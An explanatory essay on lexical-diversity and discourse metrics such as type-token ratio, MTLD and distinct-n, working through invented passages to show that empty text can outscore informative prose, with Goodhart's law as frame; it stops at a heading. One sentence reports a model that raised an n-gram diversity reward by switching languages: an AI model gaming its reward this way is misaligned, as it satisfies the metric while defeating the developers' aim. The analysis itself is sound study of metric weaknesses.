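# How Meaningless Text Scores Well on Lexical Diversity and Discourse-Marker Metrics

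## Surface text metrics, Goodhart's law and text that says nothing

A surface text metric is a score that a program computes from countable features of a text's wording. The program may count the different words, the different pairs of neighbouring words, the verbs, or the words that link statements, such as "because" and "however". The program does not check what the text means. People use these scores because they are easy to compute and repeatable, and because people don't have time to read all the text that now needs grading. But fluent text with no content can score as well as informative prose, and sometimes better.

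### Uses of surface metrics

Many of these scores are reference-free metrics, which grade a text without comparing it to a model answer. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) surveys these metrics and their uses. Developers use them to compare text-generating systems, pick the best of several outputs, remove poor documents from training data, and supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where each output gets a score and the model shifts towards outputs that score higher. Automated essay scorers use similar features to grade students' work.

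Surface counts are especially common where developers want varied output, as in dialogue or story generation. Most diversity measures in these areas consider only the wording, and Ito and colleagues advise never using one without some other criterion, since making text more diverse may make it less clear.

Researchers also use surface counts to describe quality more broadly. Li, Qin and Liu Sheng (2025), in *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, had Google's Gemini Pro model write keywords, abstracts and critiques for 246 journal articles. They assessed the "linguistic quality" of the results using the share of different words, the entropy of the word frequencies (which rises as a text spreads its words over a larger vocabulary), a readability formula based on word and sentence length, and "information density", which they defined as the number of words divided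 by the number of verbs. A writer can therefore double a text's information density by replacing half of its verbs with nouns. Li and colleagues also compared the output with the original articles and asked people to judge the abstracts and critiques.

Tools for studying human writing measure far more features. *Coh-metrix* (2004) describes a program that returns more than 200 measures of cohesion, language and readability for an English text.

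The harm a misleading score does depends on how the score is used. In a table that compares two systems, it misleads readers. In a filter for training data, it changes what a model learns from, and in a reward, it changes how the model writes from then on. Filtering can also expose weaknesses that ordinary evaluation misses. Ito and colleagues cite a comparison of filters for translation data in which one metric, trained on human ratings and far more elaborate than a word count, was good at detecting faulty word order but poor at detecting numbers that differed between the source and the translation.

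### Tokens, connectives and coherence

Tokens are the running words of a text, and types are the different word forms in it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the difference with a sentence about a picnic that has 16 running words but only 14 types, because "the" occurs three times. If the comma and the full stop count as words too, the total is 18 running words. Jurafsky and Martin now use "token" only for the pieces of words that language models process, and call a running word an "instance". The names of older measures, such as the type-token ratio, keep the older sense of "token".

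An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and a bigram is a run of two. "The pump failed" contains the bigrams "the pump" and "pump failed", and a text of N tokens contains N − 1 bigrams. A part-of-speech tag is a label such as noun, verb or preposition. A tagger, the program that assigns these tags, must use context, since "count" is a verb in "outcomes count" and a noun in "the count was wrong".

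A connective is a word or phrase that signals a relation between statements. "Because" signals a reason, and "however" signals a contrast. Connectives are the discourse markers that matter most for these metrics, though the wider class also includes words like "well" and "anyway", which help manage a conversation. A connective can signal a relation that doesn't exist. If someone writes "therefore" between two statements when neither follows from the other, a program that counts connectives will still count it.

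Cohesion and coherence differ in the same way. Cohesion consists of visible links between the parts of a text, such as repeated words and connectives, while coherence means that the text makes sense as a whole. "The valve jammed. Trumpets have valves too, and therefore the trumpets restarted at two" is cohesive but not coherent. "The pump failed. Ana fetched a wrench" is easy to follow, even though its sentences share no words and have no connective.

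Cohesion is easy to count, but researchers have had to rely on human readers to judge coherence. In the Grammarly Corpus of Discourse Coherence, for example, annotators labelled the coherence of texts as low, medium or high. Automatic metrics exist, but Ito and colleagues report a study of summaries in which reference-free coherence metrics correlated only weakly with human judgments.

### Goodhart's law

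A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the quality they care about. Word variety may be a proxy for richness of content, and connectives for careful reasoning. Both are reasonable choices; for example, a writer with many things to report will probably need many different words. But according to Goodhart's law, the relationship between a proxy and the quality it stands for tends to break down once people start using the proxy as a target.

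Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who was Chief Adviser to the Bank of England (McIntyre, 2000). In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they began to target a monetary aggregate, a defined total of the money in the economy. Each country chose the aggregate that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many such relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property boom and bust of those years would explain some of this, but in a first-person account reprinted in the blog post *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that the breakdowns seemed worst for the aggregates that the authorities had chosen as targets.

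Goodhart presented the law in a paper on British monetary management at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies the paper as the first to refer to the law. The law originally stated that any regular pattern found in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart meant the line as a joke. He says in *Goodhart's law* that it rested on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

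The most quoted version came 22 years later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the audit of British universities, she argued that audit can endanger the work it is meant to check, and wrote that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her version is shorter than Goodhart's and also stronger, because it omits his "tend to".

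The catchy version of Goodhart's law, that every target ruins its measure, may be too strong. The newsletter post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* argues that it cannot be right, because Goodhart himself advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting. One way to reconcile the law with inflation targeting is to consider how close the measure is to the goal. Inflation is close to what a central bank wants to control. A monetary aggregate is an intermediate quantity, and people can move money out of it without changing inflation. Word counts look much more like the monetary aggregate, because the number of different words in a text is far from what a reader wants, which is to learn something.

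Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, state the idea more exactly. The person in charge cannot observe G(s), the true value of a state s, but can observe a proxy, M(s). The simplest way to act on the proxy is to choose a threshold c and accept every state for which M(s) ≥ c. A data filter does this when s is a document and M(s) is its score. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimization makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant sort these effects into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants.

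Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, show that how bad the Goodhart effect gets depends on how the gap between proxy and goal is distributed. They construct a case with frequent extreme gaps in which a system over-optimizes, pushing the proxy past the point where this still serves the goal.

In Goodhart's account, people under a target change their behaviour to meet it. The authorities who set the target also like to show success, and may go easy on manipulation when they notice it. Similarly, in work on text, a student can add connectives to an essay, and a research team that has announced a record diversity score has little reason to examine closely how its system reached it. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, model the student's side of the problem in general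 terms. A statistician fits a prediction formula to honest data, and the people it is later applied to alter their inputs, at some loss to themselves. The formula, which was right for the original data, is therefore biased for the new data.

The same problem affects benchmarks for AI systems. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that once developers optimize for a benchmark, its scores become less closely linked to the underlying ability and increasingly measure the optimization itself.

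Goodhart's law assumes that the proxy and the goal were correlated to begin with. Surface metrics have a further problem. Their formulas contain no term for content, so an empty text may score well even before anyone tries to optimize for the metric.

### Three kinds of empty text

Text can fail to inform in different ways, and a check that catches one may miss another. The examples here are invented.

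A **tautology** is true whatever the facts are. "A valve that is open is not closed" is true of every valve, so it tells a mechanic nothing about any particular one. Logicians use the word more narrowly, for statements that are true by their logical form, but truths by definition, such as "a broken pump is a pump that has broken", are equally uninformative. A reader can identify a tautology by asking what facts would make the statement false. If no facts would, the statement is empty. A fact-checker will not object to it, because it is true, and a program that looks for contradictions between a text and its source will not flag it, because it contradicts nothing.

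**Boilerplate** is stock wording that fits almost any subject. "We remain committed to delivering lasting value to all our stakeholders" could be false of a particular company, so it is not a tautology. Swapping the subject reveals its emptiness, since a hospital, a bank or a football club could print the same sentence. A program can approximate this test by searching a large collection of documents for the same phrases. It will wrongly flag some stock wording that has a real function, such as a standard liability clause, which binds the parties to a contract however many other contracts contain it.

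**Generated nonsense** is grammatical but senseless, as in "The jurisdiction of the valve postulates an amicable quarantine." A program can produce thousands of such sentences by filling slots with words of the right grammatical class. Searching for stock phrases won't catch them because the wording is new, and a fact-checker has no claim to check. A human reader who knows the words will notice at once, and a language model may help. Ito and colleagues describe the common practice of treating text as good when a language model assigns it a high probability (low "perplexity"). Such nonsense would probably score badly on that check, while boilerplate would probably score very well because familiar phrases are the easiest to predict.

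### Two passages of 27 words

A pair of short passages, also made up for illustration, makes it possible to work through each metric by hand. Passage A is a plain report:

> The pump failed at noon. The cause was the valve on the pump. The valve had jammed. Ana freed the valve at two, and the pump restarted.

Passage B has the sound of an argument:

> Whatever happens will happen; therefore, results matter because outcomes count. However, progress continues until it stops, and thus moving forward means advancing, while success still requires succeeding.

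A reader learns from passage A that a pump broke down, when, which part was at fault and what was wrong with that part. They also learn who fixed the pump and that it ran again about two hours after it stopped. Each statement could be false, and someone with the maintenance log could show that it was. A reader who has to keep the pump running next week knows to look at the valve.

A reader learns nothing from passage B. Its claims that whatever happens will happen, that progress continues until it stops, and that success requires succeeding are true whatever the facts. "Moving forward means advancing" explains a phrase by its synonym. "Results matter because outcomes count" is not strictly a tautology, since someone could deny that results matter, but its reason only restates the claim, and the sentence would fit into any annual report. Passage B is therefore mostly tautology with some boilerplate.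 It is not nonsense, since every clause is easy to understand.

Counting also misses the restatements in passage B, because "results" and "outcomes" are different types, as are "moving" and "advancing". Ito and colleagues point out that the usual redundancy measures count repeated n-grams and so miss content repeated in different words. Passage A, by contrast, repeats "pump" and "valve" three times each because it is about a pump and a valve.

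Several surface metrics change with text length, but both passages have 27 tokens, so length cannot explain any difference between their scores. Two invented passages can only show that a metric can rank empty text above informative text. Finding out how often this happens in practice requires data from real essays and real models.

The scores also depend on what counts as a word or a verb, so the rules need fixing in advance:

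- Case and punctuation do not count. "The" and "the" are one type. With punctuation marks as tokens, passage A would have 32 tokens and passage B 34, and the lengths would no longer match.
- Different forms of a word stay separate. "Happens" and "happen" are two types.
- Bigrams run across sentence ends, so "noon the" is a bigram of passage A. This gives each passage 26 bigrams. If they stopped at sentence ends, passage A would have 23 and passage B 25.
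- Auxiliaries and -ing forms count as verbs. That covers "was" and "had" in passage A, and "will", "moving", "advancing" and "succeeding" in passage B. The rule favours passage B, because some taggers would label one or more of its -ing forms as nouns.

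## Type-token ratios and their length corrections

The type-token ratio (TTR) is the number of types in a text, T, divided by the number of tokens, N. It is the simplest measure of lexical diversity, a text's range of vocabulary. A text that never repeats a word scores 1, and every repetition lowers the score. Distinct-n applies the same ratio to bigrams and longer n-grams.

Passage A, the report on the pump, has 16 types in 27 tokens, so its TTR is 0.59. Passage B has 27 types in 27 tokens and scores 1.00, the highest value possible.

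Eleven tokens in passage A repeat an earlier word. Six are repeats of "the", two of "pump", two of "valve" and one of "at". Six of the seven occurrences of "the" stand directly before "pump" or "valve", so nearly all the repetition comes from naming the passage's two main objects. Repeating "valve" makes it clear that the valve on the pump, the valve that jammed and the valve Ana freed are the same one.

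Some programs reduce each word to its dictionary form, or lemma, before counting. Passage A's ratio would stay at 0.59, still lower than passage B's, which would drop to 0.96 because "happens" and "happen" become one type.

### Why the ratio falls as a text grows

Every token adds one to the denominator, but only a new word adds one to the numerator. Passage A scores 1.00 after its first sentence, 0.69 after its second and 0.59 at the end. The ratio keeps falling in longer texts because they have already used the common words.

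Heaps' law approximates the number of distinct words in a text as T ≈ c·N^β, where N is the total number of words, c is a constant and β is less than 1. Dividing by N gives TTR ≈ c·N^(β−1), which shrinks as N grows. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) estimates β at about 0.59 for human-written English texts from 11 domains. With that exponent, doubling the length of a text lowers its TTR by about a quarter.

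The effect of text length on TTR is large enough to reverse a ranking. *ArguGPT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 4,115 argumentative essays by people, mostly learners of English, with 4,038 by seven OpenAI models. Essays by GPT-2, the oldest of the models, had a higher average TTR than human essays with high grades, 0.56 against 0.44, because they were short. The GPT-2 essays contained 81 different words on average, and the high-graded human essays contained 191. Among the human essays, TTR fell as grades rose, from 0.49 for low grades to 0.45 for medium and 0.44 for high.

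### The corrections

The oldest length corrections change the denominator of the type-token ratio. Root TTR is T/√N, and corrected TTR is T/√(2N), which is root TTR divided by √2. If types grew exactly with the square root of tokens, both measures would stay constant at any length. If the growth exponent is 0.59 instead of 0.5, both rise by about 7% each time the text doubles in length.

Root TTR puts the groups in the essay data in the correct order. GPT-2 scores 6.49, and the human essays score 6.70, 7.61 and 8.99 from low grades to high. Length explains only a small part of that rise, so more varied vocabulary does seem to go with higher grades when nobody is writing for the metric. However, an automated scorer graded more than half of the human essays and may have given higher grades for varied vocabulary, which weakens this evidence.

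Moving-average TTR (MATTR) measures every text on windows of W tokens, however long the text is. A program computes the TTR of tokens 1 to W, then of tokens 2 to W + 1, and so on to the end of the text, and averages the results.

The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) is based on how many tokens a text can run before its TTR falls below 0.72. The program recomputes the TTR at each token, and when the ratio falls below that threshold, it ends the run and starts a new count at the next token. MTLD is the number of tokens divided by the number of runs, averaged over a forward and a backward reading. In passage A, the first forward run ends at the second "pump", the 13th token, where the ratio falls to 9/13.

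The remaining 14 tokens have a TTR of 0.79, still above the 0.72 threshold. MTLD counts them as a fraction of a run, (1 − TTR)/(1 − 0.72), which is 0.77 here. The forward score is therefore 27/1.77, or 15.3. The backward score is 16.4, and the average is 15.8. MTLD is undefined for Passage B because its TTR stays at 1.00. The passage completes no run and its remainder counts as zero, so the formula divides 27 by zero.

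HD-D (hypergeometric distribution diversity) is the expected TTR of a random sample of tokens, conventionally 42, drawn from the text without replacement. In a text of N tokens, a type that occurs f times appears in a sample of n tokens with probability 1 − C(N − f, n)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Adding these probabilities over all types gives the expected number of types in the sample, and dividing by n gives HD-D.

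Yule's K measures repetition, so a lower value means more diversity. Its formula is 10,000 × (Σf² − N)/N², where f is the number of times each type occurs and N is the total number of tokens. K is roughly 10,000 times the chance that two tokens picked at random are the same word. Passage A scores 768, and "the" accounts for three-quarters of that.

Both passages are too short for the usual windows and samples, so the table uses 10 tokens for MATTR and HD-D.

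| Measure | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
| TTR | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Root TTR | 3.08 | 5.20 |
| Corrected TTR | 2.18 | 3.67 |
| MATTR, windows of 10 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| MTLD | 15.8 | undefined |
| HD-D, samples of 10 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Yule's K (lower is more diverse) | 768 | 0 |

Researchers disagree about which correction to trust. McCarthy and Jarvis, in *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D* (2010), advised using several indices together because MTLD, HD-D and Maas each seemed to capture something the others missed. Bestgen, in *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts*, found that the sampling and run-based methods solve the problem of text length, but all remain sensitive to the setting that fixes the length of the pieces. For example, MATTR values from 50-token windows are not comparable with those from 500-token windows.

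Cutting every text to the same length means measuring a smaller share of the longer ones. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) studied 14,262 papers from CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, whose median paper grew from 2,704 tokens in 1982 to 10,973 in 2026. To match the papers for length, it measured the first 1,500 tokens of each. That is 41% of a typical early paper but only 15.5% of a recent one, so the sample from a recent paper includes little beyond the opening sections. The full texts gave similar trends, so this made little difference here.

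### A penalty for the wrong length

The penalty-adjusted type-token ratio (PATTR) corrects for length using a target set by the user. *A Penalty Goes a Long Way* (Deshpande, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) proposed it for choosing varied machine-written text to train other models on. The formula is T/(N + |N − L|), where T is the number of distinct words, N is the total number of words, and L is the target length in words.

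For a text shorter than the target, the denominator N + (L − N) equals L, the target length, so the score is the number of different words divided by a constant. Adding words up to the target therefore never lowers the score, and each word not already used raises it. For a longer text the denominator is 2N − L, so each word past the target adds two to it.

Deshpande and colleagues tested the formula on more than 20 million words of video scripts from seven models. Each model wrote 12,000 scripts, covering every combination of 120 topics, ten styles and ten sets of formatting instructions. Changing the formatting instructions alone could move one model's average script length between about 200 and 400 words, and for nearly all the models the shortest scripts had the highest raw TTR.

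To measure this bias, they took the ten scripts that a model had written for the same topic and instructions, found the one each metric scored as most diverse, and counted how often it was among the shortest quarter. If length had no effect on the scores, this would happen about 25 to 30% of the time. For compression ratio, which measures repetition by how much a file compressor can shrink the text, it happened 37 to 67% of the time across the three models reported, even though the ratio was computed on only the first 128 words. For MATTR with 32-word windows, the range was 20 to 43%. Some of this may not be a fault in the metric, since a model could well repeat itself more in longer scripts.

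PATTR picked a short script less than 2% of the time with a target of 600 words, but 29%, 65% and 90% of the time for the three models with a target of 200. The penalty therefore replaces an accidental length bias with one the user chooses, and a badly chosen target can make the bias worse.

The scripts that PATTR selected also overlapped less with one another. For the ten top-ranked scripts, PATTR did better than both rivals in 14 of 16 comparisons. But those comparisons counted shared words and phrases, so they only tested PATTR against other measures of wording. Nobody judged whether the selected scripts were good, and Deshpande and colleagues warn against using PATTR as a proxy for overall quality.

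### What the corrections leave out

All these formulas use the number of tokens in a text and how often each type occurs. MATTR and MTLD also use the order of the tokens, and PATTR uses a target length. None of them uses anything about a word except whether it matches another word. Replacing each word in passage A with its own nonsense word, such as "blick" for every "pump" and "dorn" for every "valve", would make the passage unreadable without changing any score in the table.

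Dubois and colleagues had the small model Llama-3.2-3B write counterparts to 2,000 human texts under 37 settings. The human texts had an average MTLD of 95. Raising the temperature makes a model choose unlikely words more often, and at 1.3 the model produced nonsense with an MTLD of 15,265, far more than the texts' average length of 443 tokens. This is probably because of the fraction MTLD uses for unfinished runs. When a text hardly repeats a word, the formula extrapolates to a run much longer than the text.

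A mild repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse words without giving it anything more to say, raised MTLD to 428. Dubois and colleagues treated the human score as the target and counted a result far above it as a failure, which is a more sensible way to read MTLD than assuming that higher is better.

Higher diversity can also accompany prose that is harder to read. Kosch and colleagues found that the length-matched MTLD of CHI papers rose by 18.9% between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, while their Flesch reading-ease score fell by 24.1%. The Flesch formula uses only word and sentence length, so these results show a change in style, but not whether the papers conveyed more or less information.

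### Elegant variation

The cheapest way to raise any of these scores is to use a new synonym at each mention of the same thing. The lexicographer H. W. Fowler called this habit "elegant variation", and he did not mean it as praise. Applied to passage A, it gives:

> The pump failed at noon. The cause was the valve on the machine. The stopper had jammed. Ana freed the flap at two, and the device restarted.

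The new version still has 27 tokens but now has 20 types. Its TTR rises from 0.59 to 0.74 and its MTLD from 15.8 to 25.2, while its Yule's K falls from 768 to 604. This version adds no facts and is harder to follow, because a reader may wonder whether the stopper is part of the valve or a separate piece, and whether Ana freed the part that had jammed.

Replacing one occurrence of a repeated word with an unused synonym adds 1/N to the TTR in a text of N words, and it raises the length-corrected scores too. Saying something new about the pump would also add new words, but the writer would have to go and look at the pump, while finding a synonym takes only a thesaurus. Students who write for automated essay scorers can discover this too. In technical writing, these substitutions can do serious harm because a careful reader of a manual or contract assumes that a different word means a different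 thing.

### Several dimensions of diversity

The linguist Scott Jarvis thinks that a type-token ratio captures only part of what people mean by a varied vocabulary. In *Capturing the Diversity in Lexical Diversity* (2013), he drew on ecology, where researchers treat biodiversity as having several dimensions. For example, two forests can have the same number of tree species even if one is almost entirely pines.

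Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, list seven such dimensions for text. Volume is the text's length, and abundance is the number of different words. Variety-repetition is what TTR and related measures capture. Evenness is how equally the tokens are spread over the types, and dispersion is how far apart repetitions of a word are. Disparity is how much the words differ from one another, and specialness is the presence of particular words that make a text seem richer. They also credit George Zipf with noticing in 1935 that lexical diversity has more to do with redundancy than with repetition. Passage B illustrates the difference, since it restates itself in new words.

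Kendro and colleagues measured all the dimensions except specialness in essays by people and by language models. They recruited 240 people online, with 30 native and 30 non-native speakers of English at each of four levels of education, from high school to doctorate. Everyone answered the same question from an English exam, whether broad knowledge is better than specialization, in at least 250 words. Four ChatGPT models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and o4-mini, each answered it 30 times. The table gives the lowest and highest averages among the eight human groups and among the four models.

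| Dimension | What the program counted | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | tokens | 266–287 | 350–543 |
| Abundance | different lemmas | 127–138 | 207–313 |
| Variety-repetition | MATTR, as different words per 50 | 38.3–38.7 | 41.3–45.0 |
| Evenness | spread of tokens over types | 0.97 | 0.98–0.99 |
| Disparity | words sharing a sense | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Dispersion | repeats within 20 words (lower is more diverse) | 16.1–16.8 | 4.8–8.7 |

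The models scored as more diverse than the human writers on all six measures, and the two newest models differed more from the humans than the two older ones did. A classifier given only the last four measures, which do not depend on length, correctly labelled 70 of 72 test essays as human or machine. Earlier results were mixed, with some models scoring as less diverse than people. Liu and colleagues, for example, found that skilled learners of English matched or beat GPT-3.5 on most measures of vocabulary.

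Among the human writers, the diversity measures could not distinguish people with doctorates from people who had finished high school, or native speakers from non-native speakers. A classifier trained to guess education level got 26% right, where chance would give 25%. The task may partly explain this, since the question required no special knowledge and a flat fee gave the writers a reason to hurry. Nobody graded the essays, so the study does not show whether the models' essays were better or emptier. It does show that vocabulary scores can differ greatly between chatbots and people without differing as much between people with doctorates and people with high school diplomas.

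Measuring more dimensions of diversity still does not check content. Disparity comes closest to doing so because it uses WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, to find words in a text that share a sense. But Kendro and colleagues count a higher value as more diversity, so synonyms raise this score too. In passage B, "results" and "outcomes" share a sense, as do "matter" and "count". Passage B would tie with passage A on volume and probably beat it on the other five measures.

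### Longer empty texts

Passage B has a perfect TTR partly because it is short. It never uses "the", which is hard to avoid for a whole page, and a writer who can only repeat that success is success soon runs out of synonyms. Printing the passage twice would halve its TTR to 0.50. A maintenance log that continued into the next day would instead add words for new parts, faults and people. Over several pages, real subject matter steadily supplies new words, so an empty text of that length would need another source of them.

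Small language models often repeat themselves. Liu and colleagues discarded 481 machine essays for repeating their own sentences, and half of these came from a single small model, text-babbage-001. The essays they kept from that model still had a TTR of only 0.40, lower than that of any group of human essays. Diversity measures are good at catching this kind of repetitive, empty text.

These measures are much less likely to detect meaningless text that uses many synonyms or covers many topics. Boilerplate can move from customers to staff to the environment, picking up new words each time without saying anything specific about any of them. Large models have plenty of synonyms and topics to draw on. In the study by Kendro and colleagues, o4-mini's essays averaged 313 different words in 501, a ratio of about 0.62. The human essays had a ratio of about 0.48, even though they were little more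 than half as long, which should have made their ratio higher.

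## Distinct-n and how it scores nonsense

Researchers introduced distinct-n to detect chatbots that gave everyone the same answer. In the mid-2010s, dialogue systems trained on millions of messages and replies chose the most probable reply to each message. Li, Galley and colleagues found that this was usually a safe one (*A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, 2015). When they asked "How old are you?", a system trained on film subtitles ranked "I don't know" first and "Twenty-five" well below it. Four stock replies, including "I don't know what you are talking about" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of the system's replies.

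A reply such as "I don't know" is a very short piece of boilerplate that fits almost any message, so the new system penalized such replies. For a message S, it searched for the reply T with the highest value of log p(T|S) − λ log p(T). Here p(T|S) is the probability of the reply given the message, p(T) is its probability whatever the message, and λ sets the size of the penalty. "I don't know" loses much of its score because it is probable everywhere, while "Twenty-five" loses less because it is probable mainly after questions about age.

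To measure the improvement, Li and colleagues counted the different words and bigrams across all the generated replies and divided each count by the total number of words. They called the results distinct-1 and distinct-2. On Twitter conversations, distinct-2 rose from 0.107 for the ordinary system to 0.270 for a variant of the new one, and human judges preferred the new replies.

The same experiment gave an early reason for caution about distinct-n. An older system, which treated replying as a kind of translation, had a distinct-2 of 0.351, but judges who were told to prefer specific replies to generic ones liked its replies least. They preferred the new system to the older one by 0.29 points and to the ordinary system by 0.11. Li and colleagues also added a standard technique for making outputs differ from one another. It produced variations such as "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue",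 which raise a count of different words without giving the user an answer.

### Distinct-2 of the two passages

Most researchers now divide by the number of n-grams instead of the number of words, so that a text with no repeated n-grams scores 1. Passage A has 22 different bigrams out of 26, for a distinct-2 of 0.85. It falls below 1 only because "the pump" and "the valve" each occur three times. Passage B never repeats a bigram and scores 1.00. With the original denominator of 27 words, the scores would be 0.81 and 0.96.

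The gap is smaller than for the type-token ratio, because a repeated word often has new neighbours. All 25 trigrams in each passage are different, so both passages have a distinct-3 of 1.00. Using longer n-grams therefore penalizes a writer less for staying on one subject, but it also makes short texts harder to tell apart.

Unlike the type-token ratio, distinct-n depends on word order. One might expect this to help against nonsense, but here are the words of passage A in a scrambled order:

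> The noon pump the failed valve the two at the jammed was the and pump cause the on valve had the restarted Ana valve at freed pump.

The type-token ratio is still 0.59, but distinct-2 has risen from 0.85 to 1.00. Scrambling broke up "the pump" and "the valve", and no other pair repeats. Grammar keeps certain words together, such as an article and its noun, so a sensible text on one subject tends to repeat short sequences that a random arrangement of the same words does not. Models in training can find other shortcuts, and *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes a model that raised an n-gram diversity reward by switching languages.

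### Correcting for length

Distinct-n falls as texts get longer, for the same reason as the type-token ratio. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, demonstrated this by drawing sets of 2,000 artificial sentences at various lengths from one fixed distribution of words. The underlying diversity never changed, but the score dropped sharply with length. A developer could therefore raise a system's ranking by adjusting a single setting to shorten its replies, without making them any more varied.

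Their expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) replaces the total number of tokens with the number of different tokens one would expect from random draws:

EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

N is the number of different tokens, C is the total number of tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary. If every draw picks one of the V tokens with equal probability, one draw misses a particular token with probability (V − 1)/V, and all C draws miss it with probability ((V − 1)/V)^C. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that the token turns up at least once, and multiplying by V gives the expected value of N.

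Liu and colleagues suggest a common vocabulary size of 30,522, taken from the language model BERT. For a text of 27 tokens, the denominator is then 26.99, so the scores of passages A and B remain 0.59 and 1.00. The correction becomes important in large samples. With 30,522 tokens, the denominator is about 19,300 and the score is 58% higher than the uncorrected ratio.

The correction does much less for longer n-grams. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which still reports distinct-n, EAD and related scores for sets of ten outputs, replaces V with V^n. A vocabulary of 30,522 words allows about 932 million bigrams, so the adjustment changes the score by only about 0.05% even in a sample of a million bigrams. This version of EAD for bigrams is therefore almost the same as plain distinct-2 and keeps its length bias.

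For single words, EAD agreed better with human ratings than the original score did. Across ten dialogue systems, its rank correlation with those ratings was 0.62 on one dataset and 0.65 on another, compared with 0.42 and 0.62 for the original. But the raters' instructions defined diversity as the use of many different words and illustrated it with strings of single letters, such as "a d e v s". A rater could follow these instructions perfectly without considering whether the replies meant anything. Liu and colleagues also found that EAD still fell with length on Twitter data, and they advise checking for this in the training data before using EAD.

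### Self-BLEU

BLEU, a machine translation metric, measures how many of a translation's n-grams also occur in human reference translations. Self-BLEU, from the benchmark *Texygen* (2018), calculates BLEU for each of a system's outputs using the others as references, then averages the results. A high self-BLEU means that the outputs share many phrases, so a lower score indicates more diversity. In *Texygen*'s comparison of early text generators, LeakGAN had a self-BLEU-5 of 0.78, compared with 0.41 for a plain language model.

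Self-BLEU is slow on large collections because it compares every output with every other. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) estimated that Self-BLEU and similar pairwise scores would take 48 to 800 hours to compute for about 50,000 instructions. Like distinct-n, Self-BLEU can't detect that two outputs make the same point if they share no phrases.

### Temperature and content

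Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested what these metrics measure. They produced sets of responses while varying one known aspect of diversity, then calculated the rank correlation between that aspect and each metric's scores. A rank correlation of 1 means the metric puts the sets in exactly the right order, and 0 means there is no relationship.

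The first test used sets of ten responses that a model generated at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. The model had to finish stories, reply to comments or continue three-word prompts. For a story about a fire next door, four of the five endings shown for temperature 0.25 are "It was a fire." At 1.1, the endings include "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was." Raising the temperature increased both variety and nonsense, so a metric that rises with temperature may be responding to either.

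The second test used human writers. Each wrote five responses that differed in content, then chose one and rephrased it five times, so the second set varied only in wording. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one set with varied content included "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", while a rephrased set included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull".

The table gives the correlations. The three BERT scores are neural metrics, which use a language model to estimate how similar two sentences are. For the human scores, ten people rated the diversity of each set.

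| Score | Temperature: stories | Temperature: replies | Temperature: prompts | Content: stories | Content: replies | Content: prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Shared n-grams (cosine) | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| BERT-STS | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
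| Sentence-BERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Distinct-n was better than people at detecting differences in temperature but much worse at detecting differences in content. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes a text's form and affects its meaning less.

Distinct-n still detected differences in content better than chance. With the best possible cut-off, it put 77% of the story sets, 67% of the reply sets and 68% of the prompt sets in the right group, where guessing would give 50%. Human ratings reached 95%, 81% and 89%. Distinct-n's better-than-chance result fits the idea that people with different things to say usually need different words. To remove that advantage, Tevet and Berant selected 3,000 sets in which distinct-n did not correlate with content diversity. On replies from this harder collection,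 human ratings still had a correlation of 0.7 with content diversity, and the best neural metric 0.6.

Neural metrics still lead on these tests. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) tried a new score in *I've Seen How This Goes* that combines diversity with a perplexity-based measure of plausibility, but Sentence-BERT beat it on every set of human-written responses. They also noticed a flaw in the test, because writers often chose a dramatic response to rephrase, so the low-diversity sets differ from the others in more than diversity.

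Counting words may be enough, though, when real differences in diversity are large. Khoriaty and colleagues sampled a language model at four stages of its training, from the raw model to the finished assistant. The responses became less diverse as measured by EAD, and also as measured by Sentence-BERT and the new score.

### Scores based on meaning

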